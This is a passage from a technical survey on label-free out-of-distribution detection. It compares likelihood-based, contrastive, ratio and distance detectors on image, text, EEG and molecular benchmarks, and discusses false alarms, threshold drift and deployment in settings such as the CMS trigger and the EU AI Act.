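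Parmar, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Spatially-Adaptive Multilayer Selection for GAN Inversion and Editing*, come closest to detecting unfamiliar pictures before editing. They train a network to predict, from the photograph alone, how badly each type of code will reproduce each region. Because the predictions are noisy, they average them within each object or area that a separate segmentation model identifies. The editor then uses a simpler code for easy regions and a more flexible one for hard regions. An engineer could also average the predicted errors over the whole picture and reject pictures above a threshold, but Parmar and colleagues use the predictions only to choose codes.

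*Out-of-domain GAN inversion via Invertibility Decomposition for Photo-Realistic Human Face Manipulation* (Yang, Xu and Chen, 2022) argues that reconstruction error does not reliably identify unfamiliar regions, because familiar regions have errors too. For instance, if the edge of a person's hair is slightly out of place in the reconstruction, the pixels there differ from the photograph even though hair is familiar. The paper's method first aligns the generated features with the photograph, then marks the regions that still do not match and copies them from the photograph.

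The alignment step reduced the marked area from 31% of pixels to 24%. Training included a target of 25% to 30% for this area, so the 24% figure does not measure how much of a typical portrait is unfamiliar. With a looser target, the method marked nearly everything except the eyes and mouth. The marks are useful for deciding what to copy, but their total area is a poor OOD score.

Song and colleagues preserve the hat and microphone without having to recognize them as unfamiliar. They estimate a mask M of the area that the edit should change and combine the two pictures:

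result = M × edited picture + (1 − M) × photograph

A second network removes the ghostly double edges this can leave. The method protects an unusual object only if the object is outside the edited area. If a microphone covers part of the mouth and the user asks for a smile, the editor still has to generate the area around it.

### Diffusion and instruction-following editors

Newer editors use the source picture differently. One common diffusion method adds noise to the picture, then removes it while following a description of the desired result. The model fills in whatever the noise erased, so it may replace an unusual object with something more familiar. Instruction-following editors usually generate a new picture from the instruction and an encoded copy of the source picture. Neither method requires the editor to calculate how probable the source picture is.

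Such an editor can also change parts of a picture that the user wanted to keep. *Seeing the Edit* (2026) notes that the editor Nano-Banana regenerates the whole image, even for a local edit.

The GAN failures may not carry over to these editors, because a broad training set probably includes many cats, hats and off-center faces. Unusual medical scans or technical drawings might still cause failures, but showing this would require comparing edits of familiar and unfamiliar source pictures. Neither *Seeing the Edit* nor *EditInspector* (2025), a benchmark for checking edits, makes that comparison.

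The literature on image editing documents the need for detection better than it documents methods for it. The GAN papers show many pictures that should have triggered a warning, but their methods try to repair the edit instead of rejecting the picture. The two papers on newer editors examine pictures after editing.

*Seeing the Edit* tests whether a detector can tell that someone has edited a photograph. Detectors trained on some kinds of edit did almost as well on other kinds, with AUROCs within 2.6 percentage points. But all the edits came from Nano-Banana, so the detectors may have learned to recognize traces of that editor. Those traces appear only after editing and don't show whether the source picture was familiar.

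*EditInspector* tests whether a model can judge if an edit followed its instruction, which is closer to what a user needs to know. On 120 examples from outside the checker's training data, fine-tuning raised balanced accuracy from 54.2% to 59.2%, where guessing gives 50%. Before fine-tuning, the model accepted 111 of the 120 edits. If half of the edits were correct, the fine-tuned model rejected 34 of the 60 bad ones and 23 of the 60 good ones. Newer models would probably do better. Checking afterward can also catch failures on familiar pictures, but only after the system has used the computing time to make the edit.

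To test directly whether detection can predict failed edits, researchers would score the source pictures, edit them, and have people rate the edits without seeing the scores. They should report results separately for each kind of edit, because relighting can work on a picture where adding eyeglasses fails. They should also compare pictures within the same category. Otherwise, a detector could look useful just by distinguishing faces from bedrooms, even if it could not predict which portraits an editor would spoil.

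## Whether deployed systems need density-based detection

The fifth premise of the argument for density-based detection is that no other label-free method works as well. Whether this is true depends on which methods count as density-based.

Density-based detection, narrowly defined, uses the likelihood of the raw input, meaning the pixels of an image or the tokens of a text. Perplexity, the typicality test and the complexity correction all do this. Broadly defined, it includes any label-free estimate of where the in-distribution data lie, in whatever space works best. Only the broad definition covers fitting a single Gaussian to a network's features or measuring the distance to the nearest training examples. Softmax confidence and guard models meet neither definition. A few detectors fall in between, such as DUO, which trains a diffusion model on the images themselves but never computes their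 likelihood.

Deployed systems don't need likelihood-based detection if a detector that ignores likelihood does as well without labels. The broader claim that they need some model of the in-distribution data is harder to refute, because a detector that learns only from those data has to summarize them somehow.

### Learning from altered copies

Contrastive learning uses unlabeled pictures. It makes two copies of each picture, cropped or recolored differently, and trains a network to produce similar features for copies of the same picture and dissimilar features for copies of different pictures.

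Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, also rotate each picture by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and train the network to treat the rotated versions as different pictures. The rotations stand in for unfamiliar inputs. The basic score, which is higher for familiar pictures, is

s(x) = max_m sim(z(x), z(x_m)) × ‖z(x)‖

Here z(x) is the feature vector of picture x, sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and the maximum is over all training pictures x_m. A picture counts as familiar if its feature vector is long and points in nearly the same direction as that of some training picture. Length matters because training tends to lengthen the feature vectors of in-distribution pictures. The full method averages this score over the rotations and adds the output of a classifier that recognizes the rotations.

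With CIFAR-10 as the training data, CSI detected SVHN house numbers with an AUROC of 0.998, while Glow's likelihood scored 0.083. *SSD* (Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal, 2021) reached 0.996 with ordinary contrastive training followed by the label-free Mahalanobis distance. Both networks learned only from CIFAR-10, so their success can't come from earlier training on the "unfamiliar" pictures, though such training may explain some of the results with DINOv3.

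Labels can still help. When Sehwag and colleagues used ImageNet as the in-distribution data, SSD had an AUROC of only 0.452 on ImageNet-O, a collection of photographs from outside the in-distribution classes. The same distance reached 0.755 with features learned from labels. On textures, SSD did better, with 0.954 compared with 0.851 for the features learned from labels.

Contrastive detectors also need someone to decide which alterations matter. Tack and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, using one class at a time as the familiar data. The average AUROC fell from 0.879 to 0.765 when they trained the network to treat a rotated picture as the same picture, and rose to 0.943 with the full method, which treats it as a different picture. For close-up photographs of textures, which look much the same at any angle, rotation made detection worse, and adding noise worked better. An engineer can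 choose the alteration without OOD examples by checking how easily a plain contrastive detector tells altered pictures from originals. It is less obvious which alteration would serve the same purpose as rotation for a bank customer's message.

### A class for every training example

Softmax confidence normally requires class labels, but an engineer can treat every training example as its own class. Rafiee, Gholamipoor and Kollmann (2020), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection from Semantic Similarity Scores*, start from this idea. They use contrastive features to find the training example x′ closest to a new input x. A second network then estimates

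s(x, x′) = log [p_same(x, x′) / p_different(x, x′)]

The score compares how likely the pair is if both are versions of the same example with how likely it is if they are versions of two unrelated examples. The detector flags x if the score is low.

The alterations used in training determine which images the network treats as the same. In an example from Rafiee and colleagues, the training pictures show only white swans. If the alterations include strong color changes, the network learns to ignore color, so a black swan may not count as unfamiliar. Such a detector needs no labels, but a person still has to decide which differences are important.

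With CIFAR-100 as the training data and CIFAR-10 as OOD, the method reached an AUROC of 0.999, compared with 0.696 for SSD and 0.943 for ReSCOPED with DINOv3 features. A result so far above the others needs replication before anyone relies on it. The AUROC also fell to 0.729 when the "different" pairs included strongly distorted copies of the same picture. Using this test to decide whether to include those copies would be tuning on outliers.

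### Boundaries, neighbors and ratios

One-class classifiers draw a boundary around the training data. Deep SVDD, for example, trains a network to place all training examples near a single point and uses the distance from that point as the OOD score. In the comparison by Sehwag and colleagues, its AUROC on CIFAR-10 and SVHN was 0.145, which means that, like likelihood, it usually rated OOD images as more normal than in-distribution ones. The boundary approach itself is probably not the problem, since a one-class support vector machine reached 0.955 on this pair when Morningstar and colleagues fitted it to the statistics of a Glow model. Nearest-neighbor distances also came within a fraction of a percentage point of a diffusion model's likelihood when both used DINOv2 features.

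A detector can even estimate a density ratio without modeling either density. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Class Ratio Estimation*, train a binary classifier to tell in-distribution images from a broad background collection. If the classifier sees equal numbers of both, Bayes' rule gives

p_in(x) / p_background(x) = p(in | x) / p

If the classifier gives an image an 80% probability of being in-distribution, the ratio is 4. If it gives 20%, the ratio is 0.25. A low ratio suggests an unfamiliar image. Earlier methods computed the same kind of ratio with two generative models, but this approach needs only one ordinary classifier.

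The method's accuracy depends on the background collection. With 80 Million Tiny Images as the background, a CIFAR-10 detector had an AUROC of 0.982 on SVHN and 0.859 on CIFAR-100. When Zhang and colleagues instead used only cropped and enlarged pieces of the CIFAR-10 images, the AUROC barely changed on SVHN but fell to 0.547 on CIFAR-100. The version using Tiny Images resembles outlier exposure, because it trains on a large set of other images.

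The table gives AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the training data. The figures come from different papers, so small differences mean little.

| Detector | Needed besides unlabeled CIFAR-10 images | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow likelihood | Nothing | 0.083 | 0.582 |
| Deep SVDD | Nothing | 0.145 | 0.521 |
| Binary classifier | A large background collection | 0.982 | 0.859 |
| SSD | Suitable alterations | 0.996 | 0.906 |
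| CSI | Suitable alterations | 0.998 | 0.892 |
| Rafiee and colleagues | Suitable alterations | 1.000 | 0.999 |

### Class names and data gathered in use

An engineer who can name the familiar classes can build a detector from an image–text model without labeled pictures. The detector flags any picture that matches none of the names well, and the engineer can change the list of names in minutes. However, the detector may miss changes in style or quality, since a badly exposed X-ray can still match the words "an X-ray".

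Another approach waits until the system is running and learns from what arrives, which is a mixture of familiar and OOD inputs. Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, call their method SAL. It begins with a classifier trained on labeled in-distribution data. For each incoming input x, it computes g(x), the gradient of the classifier's loss when the classifier's own prediction serves as the label. It then calculates

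τ(x) = ((g(x) − ḡ) · v)²

where ḡ is the average gradient on the labeled data and v is the direction in which the incoming gradients spread furthest from ḡ. Inputs with a high τ become candidate outliers, and SAL trains a second classifier to tell them from the labeled data.

With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, SAL wrongly accepted 1.88% of OOD images on average, at a threshold that accepted 95% of in-distribution images. A nearest-neighbor detector trained only on in-distribution data accepted 46.40% of OOD images. The comparison favors SAL because 10% of its incoming data came from the same OOD source as the test images. SAL also needs class labels, so it is not strictly a label-free alternative.

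This approach would have trouble with rare outliers. In one test with photographs of textures as the outliers, the filter wrongly selected 3.7% of familiar images and missed 30% of the outliers. If one image in ten is OOD, about 68% of the images it selects are real outliers. If one in a thousand is OOD and the filter's error rates stay the same, that falls to about 2%, so most of the images used to teach the second classifier what outliers look like are mislabeled familiar ones. Du and colleagues did not test data with less than 5% OOD images.

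Du's HaloScope applies a similar idea to language models, using a model's unlabeled answers to train a detector of false ones. It detects wrong outputs instead of unfamiliar inputs, which is often closer to what a company needs.

### What remains of the necessity claim

These results refute the narrow claim for images. CSI and SSD are trained on the same unlabeled images as a likelihood model, but they detect out-of-distribution images much better on the standard tests, including the near-OOD pair CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

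Likelihood remains competitive for text. On CLINC150, Barkley and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.903 for a single Gaussian fitted to the features of Qwen3-4B. On the same benchmark, the likelihood ratio between a fine-tuned Llama 2 and its base model had reached 0.917, and raw likelihood 0.821. The models differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that an engineer can choose between token probabilities and features according to convenience. Likelihood is therefore useful for text but not necessary.

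The broad claim that deployed systems need density-based detection is defensible largely because it includes every distance, boundary and ratio fitted to unlabeled data. It then amounts to saying that a label-free detector must learn something about familiar inputs. Even so, a deployed system doesn't strictly need such a detector. A company can restrict what its system accepts, check the output, use a guard model for known kinds of harm, or decide that occasional bad answers do little harm. A density model has a distinctive role only when the possible inputs are too varied to list, the failures are too varied to label, and an undetected failure has serious consequences.

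### Rare inputs and false alarms

In the earlier example, one input in a thousand was OOD, and the detector caught 95% of OOD inputs while flagging 5% of the others. For every 100,000 inputs, it would raise 5,090 alarms, and 95 of them would be correct. Reviewing them all at two minutes each would take about 170 hours.

A stricter threshold reduces the work but misses more out-of-distribution inputs. The table assumes that both groups' scores are normally distributed with the same spread. The detector in this example has an AUROC of 0.99.

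| False-alarm rate | OOD inputs caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 83 | 999 | 7.7% |
| 0.1% | 58 | 100 | 37% |

AUROC does not show this problem, but the area under the precision–recall curve can. For the single Gaussian on CLINC150, that area was 0.976 when familiar requests counted as positive and 0.683 when OOD requests were positive, but the AUROC was 0.903 either way.

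Whether 5,090 alarms are too many depends on how much harm each one does. At the 5% threshold there are about 53 false alarms for each correct one, so the alarms are worthwhile only if the benefit of catching an unfamiliar input is more than 53 times the harm of a false alarm. If the system would have handled half of the unfamiliar inputs correctly anyway, the benefit of preventing a failure has to be more than 105 times that harm.

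### Thresholds that stop fitting

A modest change in ordinary traffic can make a fixed threshold produce many more false alarms. In the example above, suppose that a new product or a different file format raises all scores by half a standard deviation. The AUROC doesn't change, because both groups' scores shift equally. But the false-alarm rate at the old threshold rises from 5% to 12.6%, which increases the number of false alarms from 4,995 to nearly 12,600.

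Retraining can have a similar effect. Rafiee and colleagues found that the scores of familiar examples shifted significantly between training runs, even with the same data and settings. They recommend training five times, comparing each run's scores with those of familiar test examples, and taking a majority vote. An engineer who replaces a detector therefore needs to set the threshold again, even if the incoming data hasn't changed.

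The easiest warning sign to monitor is the share of inputs that the detector flags each day, because it requires no labels. If that share rises, someone has to look at a sample of the flagged inputs to find out whether ordinary traffic has changed or many unfamiliar inputs have arrived. A few accepted inputs are also worth checking, since a fall in all anomaly scores would reduce the number of alarms and hide real failures.

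### What to do with a flagged input

A system can refuse a flagged input, refer it to a person, or log it. Refusing prevents a bad answer but makes every false alarm visible to a user. Referring the input still gets the user a response if a qualified person is available, though perhaps hours later. Logging requires almost no resources and helps developers learn what inputs their system receives, but it prevents no immediate harm.

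For a language model, the prompt check that Barkley and colleagues tested can send a flagged request to a fallback system before the reply begins. The detector can also update its score with each new token. Early scores are unstable because they average only a few tokens, so a system that refused at the first high score would stop many ordinary requests after a word or two.

The response can also vary with the score, so that a single threshold doesn't have to serve every purpose. A system might log the top 5% of inputs, send the top 0.1% to a person and refuse nothing automatically.

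### Brain recordings

The EEG study from August 2026 is one of the few to measure how a detector affects the system it protects. Bomatter and Gouk trained a classifier to judge whether recordings of brain activity were normal, using a hospital collection from more than 2,300 people. They changed the sampling rate of the test recordings from 100 to 200 measurements a second, a mismatch that can easily happen when equipment differs. The classifier was right on 80.5% of the original segments and 67.5% of an equal mix of original and altered segments, which implies about 54.5% on the altered ones.

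The classifier's confidence, measured by its maximum softmax probability, was not useful for detecting the altered segments (AUROC 0.383), and raw likelihood from a generative model did worse (0.143). Signal in the Noise, a detector that Bomatter and Gouk developed with a colleague, reached 0.989. It uses the generative model to convert each recording into noise, then tests whether the result looks like a sample from a standard normal distribution. It was usually the best method for detecting the other alterations too, though its AUROC was only 0.604 for a mild filter that removed the slowest brain waves.

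They also set a threshold for each score and let the classifier decline to answer. They chose the noise test's threshold to target a 1% false alarm rate, and the confidence check rejected predictions whose estimated chance of being correct was below 60%.

| Inputs rejected by | Original segments: answered | Original segments: accuracy | Equal mix: answered | Equal mix: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
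| Nothing | 100.0% | 80.5% | 100.0% | 67.5% |
| Noise test | 98.5% | 80.8% | 49.5% | 80.7% |
| Confidence | 88.1% | 83.8% | 89.2% | 69.3% |
| Both | 86.9% | 84.1% | 43.7% | 84.1% |

The noise test removed nearly all the altered segments but hardly improved accuracy on the original ones. Filtering by confidence removed few altered segments but improved accuracy on the originals, because it identified familiar recordings that were hard to judge. A hospital would want both checks, and only the noise test requires a generative model.

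This is good evidence for modeling the data, but not for using their likelihood. The main comparison is between generative models and scores from a supervised classifier, so it does not test whether a strong label-free encoder with a simple distance would match the generative models on EEG, as one does on photographs.

The equal mix also exaggerates the benefit in ordinary use. If one segment in a thousand were altered, then in every 100,000 segments the noise test would catch nearly all 100 altered ones and prevent about 45 wrong answers, but it would also flag about 1,500 ordinary ones. A wrong equipment setting, however, affects every segment from a machine. The share of that machine's segments that are flagged would jump from 1.5% to more than 99%, and a technician could find the fault almost at once.

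Software could detect this fault by reading the sampling rate from the file. Bomatter and Gouk accept that specific checks can handle some known problems, but they argue for a general detector to catch changes that nobody thought to check for.

### Molecules bound to proteins

Labels are also scarce in drug discovery, where measuring how strongly a molecule binds to a protein takes laboratory work. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs*, Graber, Armegioiu and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model on the structures of 10,510 protein–molecule pairs without using their binding strengths. They withheld seven protein families from training and tested whether the model could be used to detect them as out-of-distribution.

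Likelihood helped predict where a separate model of binding strength would fail. Across eight test sets, the correlation between the median log-likelihood and that model's average error was −0.88, so the model tended to make larger errors on sets with lower likelihoods. This excludes a ninth set, the carbonic anhydrases, which had higher likelihoods than the training data. These enzymes were bound to small, simple molecules, and Graber and colleagues attribute the high likelihoods to the same bias toward simplicity that occurs with images.

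They corrected it by adding 18 measurements of the path each structure takes as the model turns it into noise, such as how direct and smooth the path is. With these, the AUROC for carbonic anhydrases was 0.951. They describe the approach as unsupervised, but the final detector fits one density to familiar structures and another to unfamiliar ones. Because it had examples of what it was supposed to detect, its results don't show how well a label-free version would perform.

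Even with that help, the diffusion detector did not always outperform simpler detectors that used features from the binding-strength model. Its AUROC averaged about 0.84 over eight test sets, compared with 0.78 for the simpler detectors, but for a family of transporter proteins it reached only 0.639, compared with their 0.919. The comparison favors the simpler detectors because their features came from a model trained on binding-strength labels and their figure for each test set is the best of five methods.

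### A detector in service, and the law

The CMS experiment at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, routinely uses a label-free detector. Protons can collide there up to 40 million times a second, too often to record every collision, so fast electronics called the trigger select which to keep. Since 2024, the trigger has included AXOL1TL, a variational autoencoder trained on ordinary collision data. It keeps collisions whose codes lie far from the center of the code space, because they might reveal physics that nobody has predicted.

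AXOL1TL fits the broad claim but not the narrow one, because it scores a distance between codes instead of computing the full likelihood. Its false alarms also do unusually little harm. Each one uses a little storage and inconveniences nobody, so physicists can set the threshold by how many extra collisions they have the capacity to record. A hospital or a bank, by contrast, has to justify each alarm to the person who deals with it.

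The European Union's AI Act requires something close to out-of-distribution detection for high-risk systems, but it doesn't prescribe a method. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system can monitor it for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. Article 15 calls for resilience to errors and inconsistencies in the system's environment. A density model could help a company meet these requirements, but so could checks on file formats, review of outputs or a log of failures.
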